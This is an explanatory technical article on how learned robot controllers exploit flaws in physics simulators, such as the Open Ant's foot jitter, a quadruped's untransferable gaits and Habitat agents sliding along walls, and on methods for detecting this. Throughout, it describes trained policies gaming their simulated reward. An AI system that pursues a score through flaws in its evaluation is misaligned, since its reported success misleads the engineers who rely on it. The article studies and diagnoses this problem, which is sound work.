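# Hardware trials as the final test for robot policies that exploit their simulators

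## Why a policy can pass every simulation check and still fail on a robot

A robot policy is a learned controller, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers commonly train policies in a physics simulator before moving them to the real robot, because simulated robots are cheap, can fall without damage, and can run by the thousand in parallel. The reality gap is the difference between a policy's behavior in simulation and on the real robot. Because of this gap, a robot may move slightly slower than it did in simulation, fall at once, or be dangerous to stand near.

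Engineers check policies in simulation first to learn the size of that gap before they risk the robot. But a check run in the training simulator contains the same errors as training did, so a policy that owes its score to one of those errors will pass the check too. A hardware trial (a run of the policy on the physical robot, with a stated task and success criterion) does not contain those errors.

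### How training in a simulator works

A physics simulator holds a numerical model of the robot and its surroundings: masses, joint limits, motor strength, the friction of the floor. It advances in small time steps, computing the next state from the present state and the motor commands. The engineer adds a reward, a number computed at every step that is high when the robot does what the engineer wants. The score of a policy is its expected return,

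J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for the average over many rollouts, a rollout being one recorded run of a policy, simulated or real.

Reinforcement learning raises J by trial and error. The algorithm runs the current policy with some randomness in its commands, identifies which commands led to more reward than usual, adjusts the network to make those commands more likely, and repeats. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) calls proximal policy optimization the de facto standard algorithm for this kind of work. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a typical setup for training a walking policy on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. It runs 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once. The physics advances 200 times a second, and the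 policy issues commands 50 times a second. The reward increases when the robot follows a commanded velocity and moves naturally, and decreases for undesirable behaviour. Training takes about 2,000 rounds of updates, or 30 to 45 minutes on one graphics card. The policy is then checked in a second simulator before it runs on the robot.

Nothing in the training loop refers to the real robot. The update rule uses only the reward, and a point counts the same whether it came from good footwork or a miscalculated floor. If a twitch of the legs gains a centimetre through a flaw in the contact calculation, training makes that twitch more likely. The next round then includes variations on it, and training favours those that gain two centimetres.

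*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot built to resemble a popular simulated benchmark. In early experiments, policies scored highly in simulation by jittering the robot's feet very fast. The jitter moved the robot forward under the simulator's contact model but not on a real floor. This is a simulator exploit, a behaviour that training selected because a simulator error made it score well. Navigation agents that slid along simulated walls are another example.

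*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a swimming robot fish, offers an explanation for why training ends up in the places where the simulator is wrong. A low-fidelity simulator is reliable roughly within the range of motions that engineers used to estimate its coefficients. Outside that range it omits physics that would have slowed the fish down, and "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The study presents this as an interpretation of its results, not a finding, because its researchers never tested an unconstrained policy on the real fish. The Open Ant's jitter does fit this explanation well.

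### Why the winning score is too high

A policy can exploit a simulator that has no gross bugs. Even if the simulator's errors are small and unbiased, picking the policy with the best score favors errors that raise scores, so the winning score tends to be too high.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the simulated scores of n policies, each equal to the policy's true score plus an error that averages to zero. Then

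E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ]).

Whatever the errors are, the highest score is at least as high as any given policy's score, including that of the truly best policy. So the average highest score is at least as high as the truly best policy's average score, and the two averages are equal only if that policy always scores highest.

If ten gaits all truly cover 1.0 m in some fixed time, and the simulator's error on each is independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the gait that scores best in simulation will usually be overestimated. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so that gait will appear to cover 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.54 metres on average, or about 1.3 m, but it will cover 1.0 m on the real robot. The average overestimate grows with the number of gaits compared, from 0.11 m with two gaits to 0.34 m with fourteen.

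Selection isn't useless here. Suppose that the gaits do differ, with true distances spread by the same 0.2 m. The winner then appears to cover about 1.44 m and really covers about 1.22 m on average, so half of the apparent gain is real. But the score alone doesn't tell the engineer which half. (Real shortfalls can be far worse than these, as with a small quadruped in 2013 whose simulated gait covered a third of the distance on the real robot.)

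The 0.2 m error comes from how this simulator treats this gait, so the gait will cover 1.3 m in the simulator every time. Running the winner again would expose the error only if it varied randomly from run to run.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for decision analysts who rank options by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they choose. Lupu and colleagues found something similar with their robot. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten with simulated speeds spaced evenly from 13 to 23 cm/s, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot. The trials were too short to establish the exact order, and a trailing cable sometimes caught the robot's legs. Still, Lupu and colleagues rightly conclude that a simulator that ranks policies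 wrongly is a poor tool for picking one out of thousands.

### Testing a policy across many simulators

A natural remedy is to stop relying on one simulator. Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters during training (friction, masses, delays) so that the policy does not depend on one set of values. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, went a step further and tried to estimate how much overestimate was left. Write ξ for one simulator's parameters, θ for the policy's, and J(θ, ξ) for the policy's score in that simulator. Training on n sampled simulators maximizes the average score over the sample, Ĵₙ(θ). The simulation optimization bias is

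b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)],

where both maxima run over θ. This is the selection argument again, with sampled simulators as the source of error, so b is never negative. It shrinks, or at least does not grow, as n increases.

Nobody can compute b directly, because the second term is an average over infinitely many simulators. The method of Muratore and colleagues, called SPOTA, gets at it by comparison:

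1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets. On each, train a reference policy, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and the same sensor noise, and record by how much the reference wins.
4. From those differences, compute an upper confidence bound on the average. If it lies below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise draw larger sets and go back to the first step.

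The references have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If a little extra training on a new set gives a reference a large lead, the candidate was overfitted to its own set. The average lead equals the candidate's true shortfall plus the bias, b. Since the shortfall cannot be negative, the average lead is an upper bound on b. This reasoning assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy for each set, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. When a reference does worse than the candidate, the procedure substitutes a better reference or counts the difference as zero.

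Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real devices, a motorized plate that must keep a ball at its centre and a cart that must balance a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but they failed in 38 of 40 rollouts on the real plate and in all 10 on the real cart. Policies trained on randomized simulators mostly transferred to the real devices.

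That good result for randomization does not cover an error that every sampled simulator shares. If each of the ten gaits is scored by its average over 25 simulators, and the errors are independent from simulator to simulator, their standard deviation falls from 0.2 m to 0.04 m. The winner then appears to cover 1.06 m, which is close to the true distance. If all 25 simulators make the same error on the same gait, the winner still appears to cover 1.3 m. SPOTA's comparison does not detect this shared error either, because the candidate and the reference collect the same unearned reward, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Muratore and colleagues state that the estimate assumes reality lies within the range of sampled simulators, which no one can guarantee for a real machine. The assumption may have failed for their own cart, since every policy lost more on it than on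 the plate. They suspect effects that none of their simulators modelled, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) shows how abruptly performance can drop outside the range of conditions sampled in training. Its researchers trained humanoid walking policies with domain randomization, then tested them in simulation with a spring-like joint stiffness that had not been among the randomized parameters. The policies from two of the three training runs collapsed completely, and the third moved at 0.00 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s.

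Checking a simulator against recorded data has the same weakness, because the records cover only what the robot did while someone was recording. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators fitted to 10,000 rows of data from a walking robot. The networks predicted held-out recordings accurately, but none of the recorded rows was a fall, and at most 0.2% of 512 predicted episodes ended in one. Policies trained in these simulators fell in all 80 episodes when the auditors replaced the network's predictions with physics.

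Evaluating a policy with a second model does not guarantee that false gains will be caught either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built an artificial version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. Standard model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. They also prove that the false gain can survive when one model chooses the policy and another, fitted to separate data, evaluates it, because both models may be biased in the same direction. Their setting is management science, but the same problem applies to checking a robot policy in a second physics engine, which catches errors specific to the first engine but misses those caused by simplifications both engines make.

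### Where simulators and robots differ

There are many such simplifications. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, sort them into four groups. (They keep the term "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments, and call the resulting difference in a policy's score the performance gap.)

The first group is dynamics. Most simulators treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid, but real links bend and vibrate. Simulators also reduce contact between foot and floor to points, simplified friction rules, or springs with dampers, whereas real materials deform and alternate between sticking and slipping. They usually leave out the battery, although a motor can deliver less torque as the battery's voltage drops.

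Simulators tend to model sensor noise as simple and constant, but real noise changes with motion, temperature and lighting. Orientation sensors also drift. These faults affect the state estimator most, the onboard software that infers position, speed and orientation from the sensors.

In actuation, simulated motors often produce the commanded torque instantly, while real motors lag and have slack in their gears. Commands to real motors also pass through manufacturers' firmware, whose filters engineers often cannot inspect. The last group, system design, includes delayed or lost messages, safety cut-offs that exist only on the real robot, and control loops that run at different rates in training and on the robot.

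Aljalbout and colleagues write that a simulator cannot match reality exactly, but that a policy can still transfer to a real robot if it tolerates the differences. Their recipe for transfer includes testing the policy on the robot, then correcting the simulator and retraining.

### Four causes of failure on hardware

A list of mismatches between the simulator and the robot helps an engineer decide where to look, but it doesn't show how a particular failure came about, and the repair depends on that. For example, one policy can learn to exploit a flaw in a contact model, while the same flaw only makes another policy stumble.

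In a simulator exploit, such as the Open Ant's jitter, an error in the simulator causes the bad behaviour. Retraining or training for longer in the same simulator will tend to produce it again. The engineer has to correct the simulator, or change the reward or the permitted commands so that the behaviour no longer increases the reward.

A much more mundane cause of failure is a modelling error that the policy did not learn to exploit. The policy walks in an ordinary way, but the error makes its commands unsuitable for the real robot. For example, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often underestimate friction, so the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get the robot moving. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, reports that stiff settings in the ankle's joint controller made the real robot unstable when its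 foot touched the ground, because of sensor noise. Softer settings fixed the problem. The general remedy is system identification, which means estimating simulator parameters from measurements of the real robot. These measurements can be simple; Lupu and colleagues measured joint stiffness by pressing one of the robot's legs onto a kitchen scale, and floor friction by standing the robot on a tilted plate.

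Improving a simulator's physics would not fix some of the failures that appear on a robot. A deployment fault, for example, lies in the software between the trained policy and the motors. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) traces a dancing humanoid's trembling, veering and falls to a corrupted configuration stored with the exported policy. The file loaded without an error message and contained the correct network. Timing can cause similar problems. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) describes policies trained to update their commands 20 times a second and then run on real robots at up to 120, with laser scanners that delivered only about 34 readings a second. At the higher rates, the policy could issue several commands between scanner readings.

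The last cause is a test condition absent from training. *SHOES* (2026) fitted shoes to a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, whose policy had learned to walk without them. The shoes visibly slowed it, and further training with shoes on restored its backward speed. The simulator may have been good enough for the robot without shoes. Causes can also overlap in a single trial. Even without shoes, the real robot reached only about 0.15 m/s backwards when commanded to reach 0.30 m/s, so something other than the shoes must also have slowed it.

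### Testing for an exploit

These causes can look the same during a hardware trial. A robot may tremble because its policy learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, because a joint controller is badly set, or because a file is corrupted. Calling all such failures exploits, or none of them, is unhelpful, so engineers need a criterion for deciding which ones are.

To test whether a policy depends on a suspected simulator flaw, researchers can first repair the flaw, change nothing else, and rerun the old policy without retraining. If its simulated score collapses, the score depended on the flaw. If the score hardly changes, the policy was not exploiting that flaw, though it may have other problems. The second step is to retrain from scratch in the repaired simulator. If the behaviour disappears, training had selected it because of the flaw. If the same behaviour returns and scores well, it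 earned reward some other way, and the collapse showed only that the old policy was sensitive to the change.

Almost any policy loses some of its score when the simulator's physics changes, so a drop after a repair to the simulator does not by itself show that a jittering policy was exploiting a flaw. Running a second policy that never jittered gives a useful comparison. If both lose a tenth of their score, the drop is just the effect of changing the physics. If the jittering policy loses nearly everything and the other loses a tenth, the case for an exploit is strong.

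Lupu and colleagues examined the flaw without using a policy. They sent rapid motor commands to the simulated robot and watched whether it slid along the ground. They then adjusted the two settings that control the softness and damping of simulated contact until the sliding stopped. This showed that the simulator could reward jitter and that the new settings removed the reward. But simulated contact can be wrong in more than one way, so only trials on the robot can show whether the repaired simulator matches the real floor.

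## A simulated gait that covered a third of the distance on a real robot

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) provides one of the most complete records of a simulator exploit. The researchers wanted a small four-legged robot, built from a hobby kit, to walk as far as possible in ten seconds. Its controller had only two adjustable numbers, so they could try nearly every setting on the real machine and compare the results with the simulator's. Ten times, they searched for a gait in simulation and ran the best one on the robot. The winning gaits averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the real floor.

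The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate controllers, scores each one, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the better ones. Like reinforcement learning, it works from the score alone. Mouret and colleagues point out that an engineer designing a gait by hand, by contrast, usually knows what the simulator gets wrong and avoids it.

In simulation the ten winning gaits covered nearly equal distances, with a standard deviation of 55 mm. On the robot the standard deviation was 425 mm, more than the average distance itself, so some gaits must have worked far better than others. An engineer could not have predicted which ones from their simulated scores.

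### Mapping every gait twice

The robot has eight motors, two in each leg. The controller sends motor i at time t to the angle

α(i, t) = (5π/12)·dir(i)·p₁ − (5π/12)·p₂·sin(2πt − φ(i)).

The constant 5π/12 is 75 degrees, the furthest a motor may turn either way. The first term is a fixed bend. Its size depends on p₁, and dir(i) is +1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, so the two diagonal pairs bend in opposite directions. The second term swings the motor back and forth, and p₂ sets how far. The phase φ(i) is zero for the upper motor of each leg and π/2 for the lower one, which therefore follows a quarter of a cycle behind. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.4, for example, a motor on the front-right leg swings 30 degrees to either side of a 15-degree bend. (The controller reads no sensors, so it is a policy only in a loose sense. If the robot slips, the commands stay the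 same.)

Both p₁ and p₂ lie between 0 and 1, so every possible gait is a point in a square. Mouret and colleagues ran 5,500 of these gaits on the real robot, measured the distances with a motion capture system, and interpolated between them to map distance across the square. At ten seconds each, that is more than 15 hours of walking, not counting the time needed to return the robot to its starting point. They then ran 5,500 gaits in simulation and mapped the distances the same way.

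The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one is noisier but has only one important peak. The maps share a large area of bad gaits, but their good areas overlap only in a small zone around a single peak. In one corner of the square, gaits scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. In the zone of overlap, many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and the simulated and real robots visibly moved alike.

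The invented gaits used earlier to illustrate the optimizer's curse had independent, random errors. On this robot, neighbouring gaits have similar errors, so a whole region of the map is wrong. Trying a few similar gaits in the simulator would not have exposed the problem, because they would all have scored well.

The maps also make it fairly clear that a gait from the bad corner can win only by exploiting a simulator error, since the real map has no peak there. A fault in the deployment software, such as a wrong motor angle, would probably have spoiled the match between simulation and reality everywhere, including the zone where the two robots moved alike.

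It is less certain which error was responsible. Mouret and colleagues blame two familiar weaknesses of simulators. Contact models are too crude to reproduce slipping, so any gait that depends on complicated contact with the floor will behave differently on the robot. Gaits that keep the robot close to falling are also hard to simulate, because small inaccuracies grow quickly when the robot is unstable. This second weakness can make a gait fail on the robot even if it gained nothing from the simulator's errors, so ordinary modelling error may explain part of the shortfall. The two effects cannot be separated using the maps, which only show where the bad gaits are.

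### Learning where the simulator is reliable

Mapping every combination of parameters is infeasible for most robots. Covering ten parameters as densely as these two would take 5,500⁵ runs, or about 5 × 10¹⁸. Mouret and colleagues therefore proposed the transferability approach, which leaves the simulator unchanged and uses a few real trials to learn where it is accurate.

Its central idea is the transferability function, which assigns to a description of a controller a score for how well the simulation matches reality. The engineer chooses both the description and the measure of the match. For the quadruped, the measure was the mismatch between two paths,

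D(x) = Σₜ ‖sₜ(x) − rₜ(x)‖²,

where sₜ(x) and rₜ(x) are the positions of the robot's centre at time t, in simulation and in reality, when it runs controller x. The smaller D is, the more transferable the controller. The researchers also tried the difference in distance covered, which is simpler but would miss two runs that ended equally far away by different routes. Calculated from the full maps, both measures marked the bad corner as untransferable and much of the other high-scoring area as transferable.

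The argument for predicting the simulator's errors rather than correcting them is that an error is often easier to recognize than to repair. For instance, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on body height would catch this. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) mention simulated robots that "explode" (their joints come apart) because this throws the main body forward at high speed. A learning algorithm can learn from a few trials that such behaviour does not transfer, but it could hardly work out the correct contact physics, or the aerodynamics missing from a simulator, from so few.

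The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run a few controllers on the robot before the search begins and record the mismatch D for each.
2. Simulate all 40 controllers in the population. Describe each by three numbers taken from its simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre, and its final heading.
3. Predict each controller's mismatch as a weighted average of the mismatches measured so far. Trials whose three numbers are closest to the controller's own count most.
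4. Breed the next generation using two separate objectives, simulated distance and predicted transferability. One controller beats another outright only if it is at least as good on both and better on one, so the population keeps a range of compromises between long gaits and reliable ones.
5. Every 20 generations, run on the robot the controller that differs most from the rest of the population, and add the result to the data for step 3.
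6. After 200 generations, discard every controller whose predicted transferability is below a chosen threshold. Of the rest, take the one that walks farthest in simulation.

The method needs only about ten real trials. Because it measures the mismatch on the real robot, it can detect an error that every simulator shares. SPOTA cannot detect such an error because it compares simulators with one another.

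### How the method did against its rivals

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports that, after 11 real trials, the method found a quadruped gait that covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m on the real robot. Compared with the gait found by searching in simulation alone, it covered about 10 cm less in simulation but 68 cm more on the real robot. The method did not find the best possible gait, which covers about 1.5 m both in simulation and on the real robot.

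Mouret and colleagues also tested three alternatives that use the real robot, running each at least ten times. The most direct evolved gaits on the robot itself, using four controllers over five generations, for a total of 20 real trials. Another started with the winner from simulation and made ten small adjustments on the robot. These improved the gait significantly, but the final gaits were still much worse than those from the transferability approach. On the maps, small steps from the bad corner are unlikely to reach a peak somewhere else, which may explain the difference.

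The remaining alternative was a surrogate model, which uses a few real measurements to predict how far a gait will move the robot. Surrogates did better than searching in simulation alone but not significantly better than evolving gaits on the robot. Unlike a simulator, a surrogate has no built-in physics, so it has to learn how gait affects distance from those few measurements.

The transferability approach produced the gaits that carried the robot farthest, by a statistically significant margin. We can infer little about larger budgets from this comparison, though, because evolution on hardware normally needs far more than 20 trials. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) cites a small wheeled robot that needed 65 hours of real running to evolve collision avoidance, and adds that robots break down under such continuous battering.

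### Jakobi's envelope of noise

An older answer to the same problem, which none of these rivals tried, was to hide the simulator's flaws behind random variation. Jakobi observed that a simulator has to be accurate only about the features that a controller relies on. The designer chooses those features, such as the way an infrared sensor responds to nearby objects, and models them as accurately as is practical. They vary everything else at random from trial to trial, so that a controller relying on it cannot score well consistently. The designer also varies the chosen features enough that a successful controller must tolerate modelling errors. Jakobi argued that if a controller relies only on the chosen features and tolerates the errors in them, the simulator's other inaccuracies do not matter.

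Domain randomization works in much the same way. Mouret and colleagues objected that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding what to randomize or by how much, so engineers had to find out by experiment. They thought it was especially unclear how to add noise for legged robots.

Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* did provide a legged example. It evolved controllers for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors and reported that they transferred perfectly. The simulator did not model legs colliding or the belly dragging on the floor, because neither happens when a robot walks well. It calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its legs, giving a leg less weight the higher it was in the air. This is physically wrong, because a leg in the air pushes nothing. But a controller that fully exploits the rule will lift every leg that is moving the wrong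 way, as a walking robot should.

Besides adding noise, Jakobi arranged the simulator's errors so that exploiting them produced good walking. This is clever, but it requires knowing beforehand what a good gait looks like. The transferability approach needs less of that knowledge but more trials on a real robot.

### From two parameters to hundreds of gaits

Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that their test was easy, with two parameters and many good gaits to find. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, 2013) later applied the approach to a harder machine, the small humanoid DARwIn-OP. Cully and Mouret list its controller among several walking controllers that each needed no more than 25 real trials.

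Cully and Mouret wanted a repertoire of simple gaits for a six-legged robot whose controller had 24 parameters. Each gait would carry the robot to a different spot, so a planner could steer by choosing among them. The algorithm rewarded gaits for reaching new spots and for their predicted transferability to the real robot, which it estimated from the simulated pattern of foot contacts. Every 50 generations, it ran one gait on the robot for three seconds. After 60 trials, or three minutes of walking, it had produced a median of 375 gaits. The whole process took about two and a half hours.

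They repeated this five times and tested 30 gaits from each repertoire on the robot. The median distance between where a gait ended in simulation and where it ended on the robot was 13.5 cm. Cully and Mouret consider this modest given the robot's size, its loose joints and the imprecision of its onboard camera, but it is a large error for gaits that travel roughly 20 to 60 cm. Every repertoire also contained some gaits with very large errors, in regions where the regression had misjudged the simulator's accuracy, even though the researchers had picked the gaits with the best predicted transferability in each area. When they used 20 real trials on a single target, the error fell to 4.5 cm. They estimate that 100 to 150 gaits in a typical repertoire are usable.

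Those outliers expose a weakness in the final step of the original procedure, which applies a threshold to a prediction that may be wrong. Choosing the farthest-walking gait among those predicted to transfer will tend to favour gaits whose mismatch the regression has underestimated, so the optimizer's curse can return. The user also has to choose the threshold, and one that is too strict leaves only a slow but well-simulated gait, while one that is too loose lets exploits through. Trying several of the surviving gaits on the robot before choosing one is a sensible precaution.

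The rule for choosing real trials is a more serious limitation for larger robots. It picks the controller least like the rest of the population, which is a good one to learn from, but ignores whether running it could damage the robot or hurt someone. That hardly matters for a kit robot that walks for ten seconds, but engineers would need to rule out dangerous commands before testing a heavy humanoid. In *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion*, Nordmoen, Nygaard and colleagues (2019) took a similar precaution with a taller four-legged robot that falls easily, capping the swing of one joint in each leg. Evolution pushed the swing to the cap. Tests showed that a larger swing would have carried the robot farther, but with movements unsuitable for the real machine.

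Nordmoen and colleagues also compared two evolved controllers, one with a fixed rhythm and one that adjusted the timing of each leg to the force on its foot. They ran the five best gaits of each kind ten times on the robot. The fixed-rhythm gaits scored much higher in simulation and lost more of their score on the robot. They still covered more ground over the full 20 seconds, because the sensor-driven gaits needed time to get going. In the second half of the run, the two kinds covered similar distances on the robot, and the sensor-driven gaits were steadier. One explanation is that the fixed-rhythm gaits had overfitted to the simulator, but the researchers say the sensor-driven controller may also not have finished evolving. They attribute most of the gap between simulation and the robot to ordinary modelling errors, such as parts that bend and trailing cables.

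The transferability approach is also harder to apply to policies that use sensors. The quadruped's controller sends the same commands every time, so one simulated run describes it well. With a neural network policy that reacts to its surroundings, the simulation may be accurate on a flat floor but inaccurate after a stumble, so a useful prediction would have to depend on the situation as well as the policy. How many real trials that would take is an open question.

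Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis wanted simulators to give a confidence level with every score, and suggested two ways to calculate it. A simulator could rerun each behaviour with slightly different friction and other settings and measure how much the score varies. This takes little computation but, like domain randomization, misses any error that all the variations share. They also suggested a public database of simulated behaviours and what happened when people ran them on real robots. That could reveal shared errors if enough people used the same simulator and recorded both their failures and their successes.

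## Navigation agents that slid along simulated walls

Engineers who have trained several policies often use a simulator to decide which one to put on the robot. This can work even if the simulated scores are all too high, as long as they rank the policies correctly. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, ranked nine navigation agents in the same order as tests on a real robot. An agent here is a simulated or real robot controlled by a policy. Under the settings of a public 2019 Habitat competition, simulated success rates predicted real ones poorly. The researchers blamed much of the mismatch on agents that pressed into simulated walls and slid along them, which the real robot could not do.

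### How sliding shortened the path

The agents had to reach a point in a building they had never seen. At each step, an agent receives a camera image, its own position and heading, and the position of the goal. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees to either side, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. Its main score is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ).

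Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that always arrives but takes routes 25% longer than necessary scores 0.8.

Pham, Luong and Le (2026) explain in *Successful but Unsafe* that Habitat keeps a map of the floor area where the agent fits. If a forward step would end outside that area, Habitat moves the end point back to the edge, without calculating the forces between the robot and the wall. An agent that touches a straight wall and heads into it at 45 degrees therefore slides about 18 cm along the wall with each 25 cm step. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, introduced this as a more realistic treatment of collisions, and it was more realistic than some earlier simulators, in which agents jumped between fixed points a metre or two apart. Video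 game engines also allow sliding, because it makes a character easier for a person to steer.

Habitat gave sliding a further advantage by measuring pᵢ as the sum of the straight lines between an agent's successive positions. Suppose an agent slides around the corner of a box, 15 cm along one side and 20 cm along the next. It has travelled 35 cm, but the straight line between its start and end points is only 25 cm long and passes through the box. Because of the max in the formula, a total shorter than the shortest possible route does not raise the score, but centimetres saved at one corner offset a detour elsewhere in the run.

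The real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it on contact, so it stays in place even if its policy keeps outputting forward commands.

### Paired trials in a scanned room

Kadian and colleagues trained the nine agents by reinforcement learning, for 500 million steps each, in scans of 72 real interiors. Three agents saw colour images, three saw depth images, and three saw depth estimated from colour images. In each group, one agent trained with sliding and perfectly accurate movements. The other two trained without sliding and with random movement errors, one at the full strength of a noise model based on LoCoBot measurements and one at half strength.

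The researchers then arranged tall cardboard boxes in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout into Habitat in about ten minutes. Every agent ran five routes in each layout, three times each, on the robot and again in the scanned copy. In these paired trials, the same policy ran from the same start towards the same goal in reality and in simulation, so any difference between the two scores had to come from chance, the scan, or how Habitat handled sensing, movement and collisions. When the researchers deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the scan's surfaces, the correlation between simulated and real scores fell by 23%.

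The 405 real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours. Safety rules required someone to watch the robot throughout, so the trials needed about five eight-hour days of supervision. The same tests took under a minute in simulation. To protect the robot, the researchers ended any run that exceeded 40 collisions, since the robot was usually stuck by then. They also replaced its arm with a laser scanner, because its wheel and motion sensors misjudged its position by about 40 cm on average, twice the distance that separated success from failure. The scanner reduced the error to about 7 cm.

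### How well the simulator ranked the agents

Kadian and colleagues summarized the pairs with a sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If sᵢ is agent i's score in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It equals 1 if real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and it is close to 0 if there is no linear trend. Overall bias doesn't affect it, so a simulator that added 0.2 to every score could still have a correlation of 1.

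With the competition's settings, the SRCC was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL. When the researchers turned sliding off and reran the same agents in simulation without retraining them, the SRCC rose to 0.844 for success rate and 0.875 for SPL. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, the number ranked in the wrong order by SPL in simulation fell from nine to five.

The 0.18 coefficient partly reflects how easy the simulated test was with sliding on. All but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated run, although their real success rates varied widely. Because the simulated scores varied so little, the coefficient depended heavily on the one exception.

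Nine agents is also a very small sample. Kadian and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their correlations, but Fisher's transformation gives approximate ones. For success rate, the 95% interval is roughly −0.55 to 0.75 with sliding on and 0.41 to 0.97 with sliding off. The simulator could therefore have been fairly good before the repair, or only mediocre after it. The overlap between the intervals does not settle whether the repair helped, because both correlations use the same real runs. Williams's test accounts for the shared runs, and the published scores are detailed enough to apply it to SPL. The rise in the SPL correlation from 0.603 to 0.875 is not statistically significant (p is about 0.14).

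The researchers tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of movement noise, and kept the one that correlated best with the real runs they had already collected. This is another reason for caution, because choosing the best of many simulators can produce the optimizer's curse, just as choosing the best of many policies can. They did not check the winning settings in a second room or with new agents. However, the winning settings differed from the competition's only in sliding, since neither included movement noise. The bump sensors are also a good reason to turn sliding off, whatever the correlation. The finding that zero noise works best has no such support. Real robots do move imprecisely, and Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model was wrong.

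### Exploit or lenient test?

The study's abstract attributes the mismatch largely to agents that had learned to exploit sliding. As with a jittering policy, we can check whether the repair lowered the scores of the agents most likely to rely on the flaw, here by comparing the change in SPL for those trained with sliding against the change for the rest of the nine.

| Input | Sliding in training | Noise in training | Real robot | Scanned room, sliding on | Scanned room, sliding off |
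|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | off | half | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | off | full | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | on | none | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | off | half | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | off | full | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | on | none | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | off | half | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | off | full | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
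| Colour | on | none | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

In the scanned room, the three agents that had trained with sliding lost 26% of their combined SPL when Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off. The other six lost nearly as much, 21%. The gap was wider in scans of furnished homes, offices and other buildings, where the agents that had trained with sliding lost 44% and the rest lost 28%.

The evidence that agents exploited sliding is therefore fairly strong in cluttered buildings and weak in a room with a few boxes. In both places, agents that had never slid during training still scored higher when the test allowed sliding. For them, sliding was an ordinary modelling error that made the test too lenient. The comparison is imperfect because the agents that trained with sliding also trained without noise.

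The three agents that trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot in this room, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". That average matched the three agents that trained without sliding and with full noise, and beat the 0.48 of the three with half noise. Among the agents that saw colour images, the one that trained with sliding scored 0.61, while the two that trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44. Turning sliding off seems to have made Habitat better for testing agents, but not necessarily for training them. The data cannot separate the effects of sliding and noise, because no agent trained with both turned off, and each combination had only one training run.

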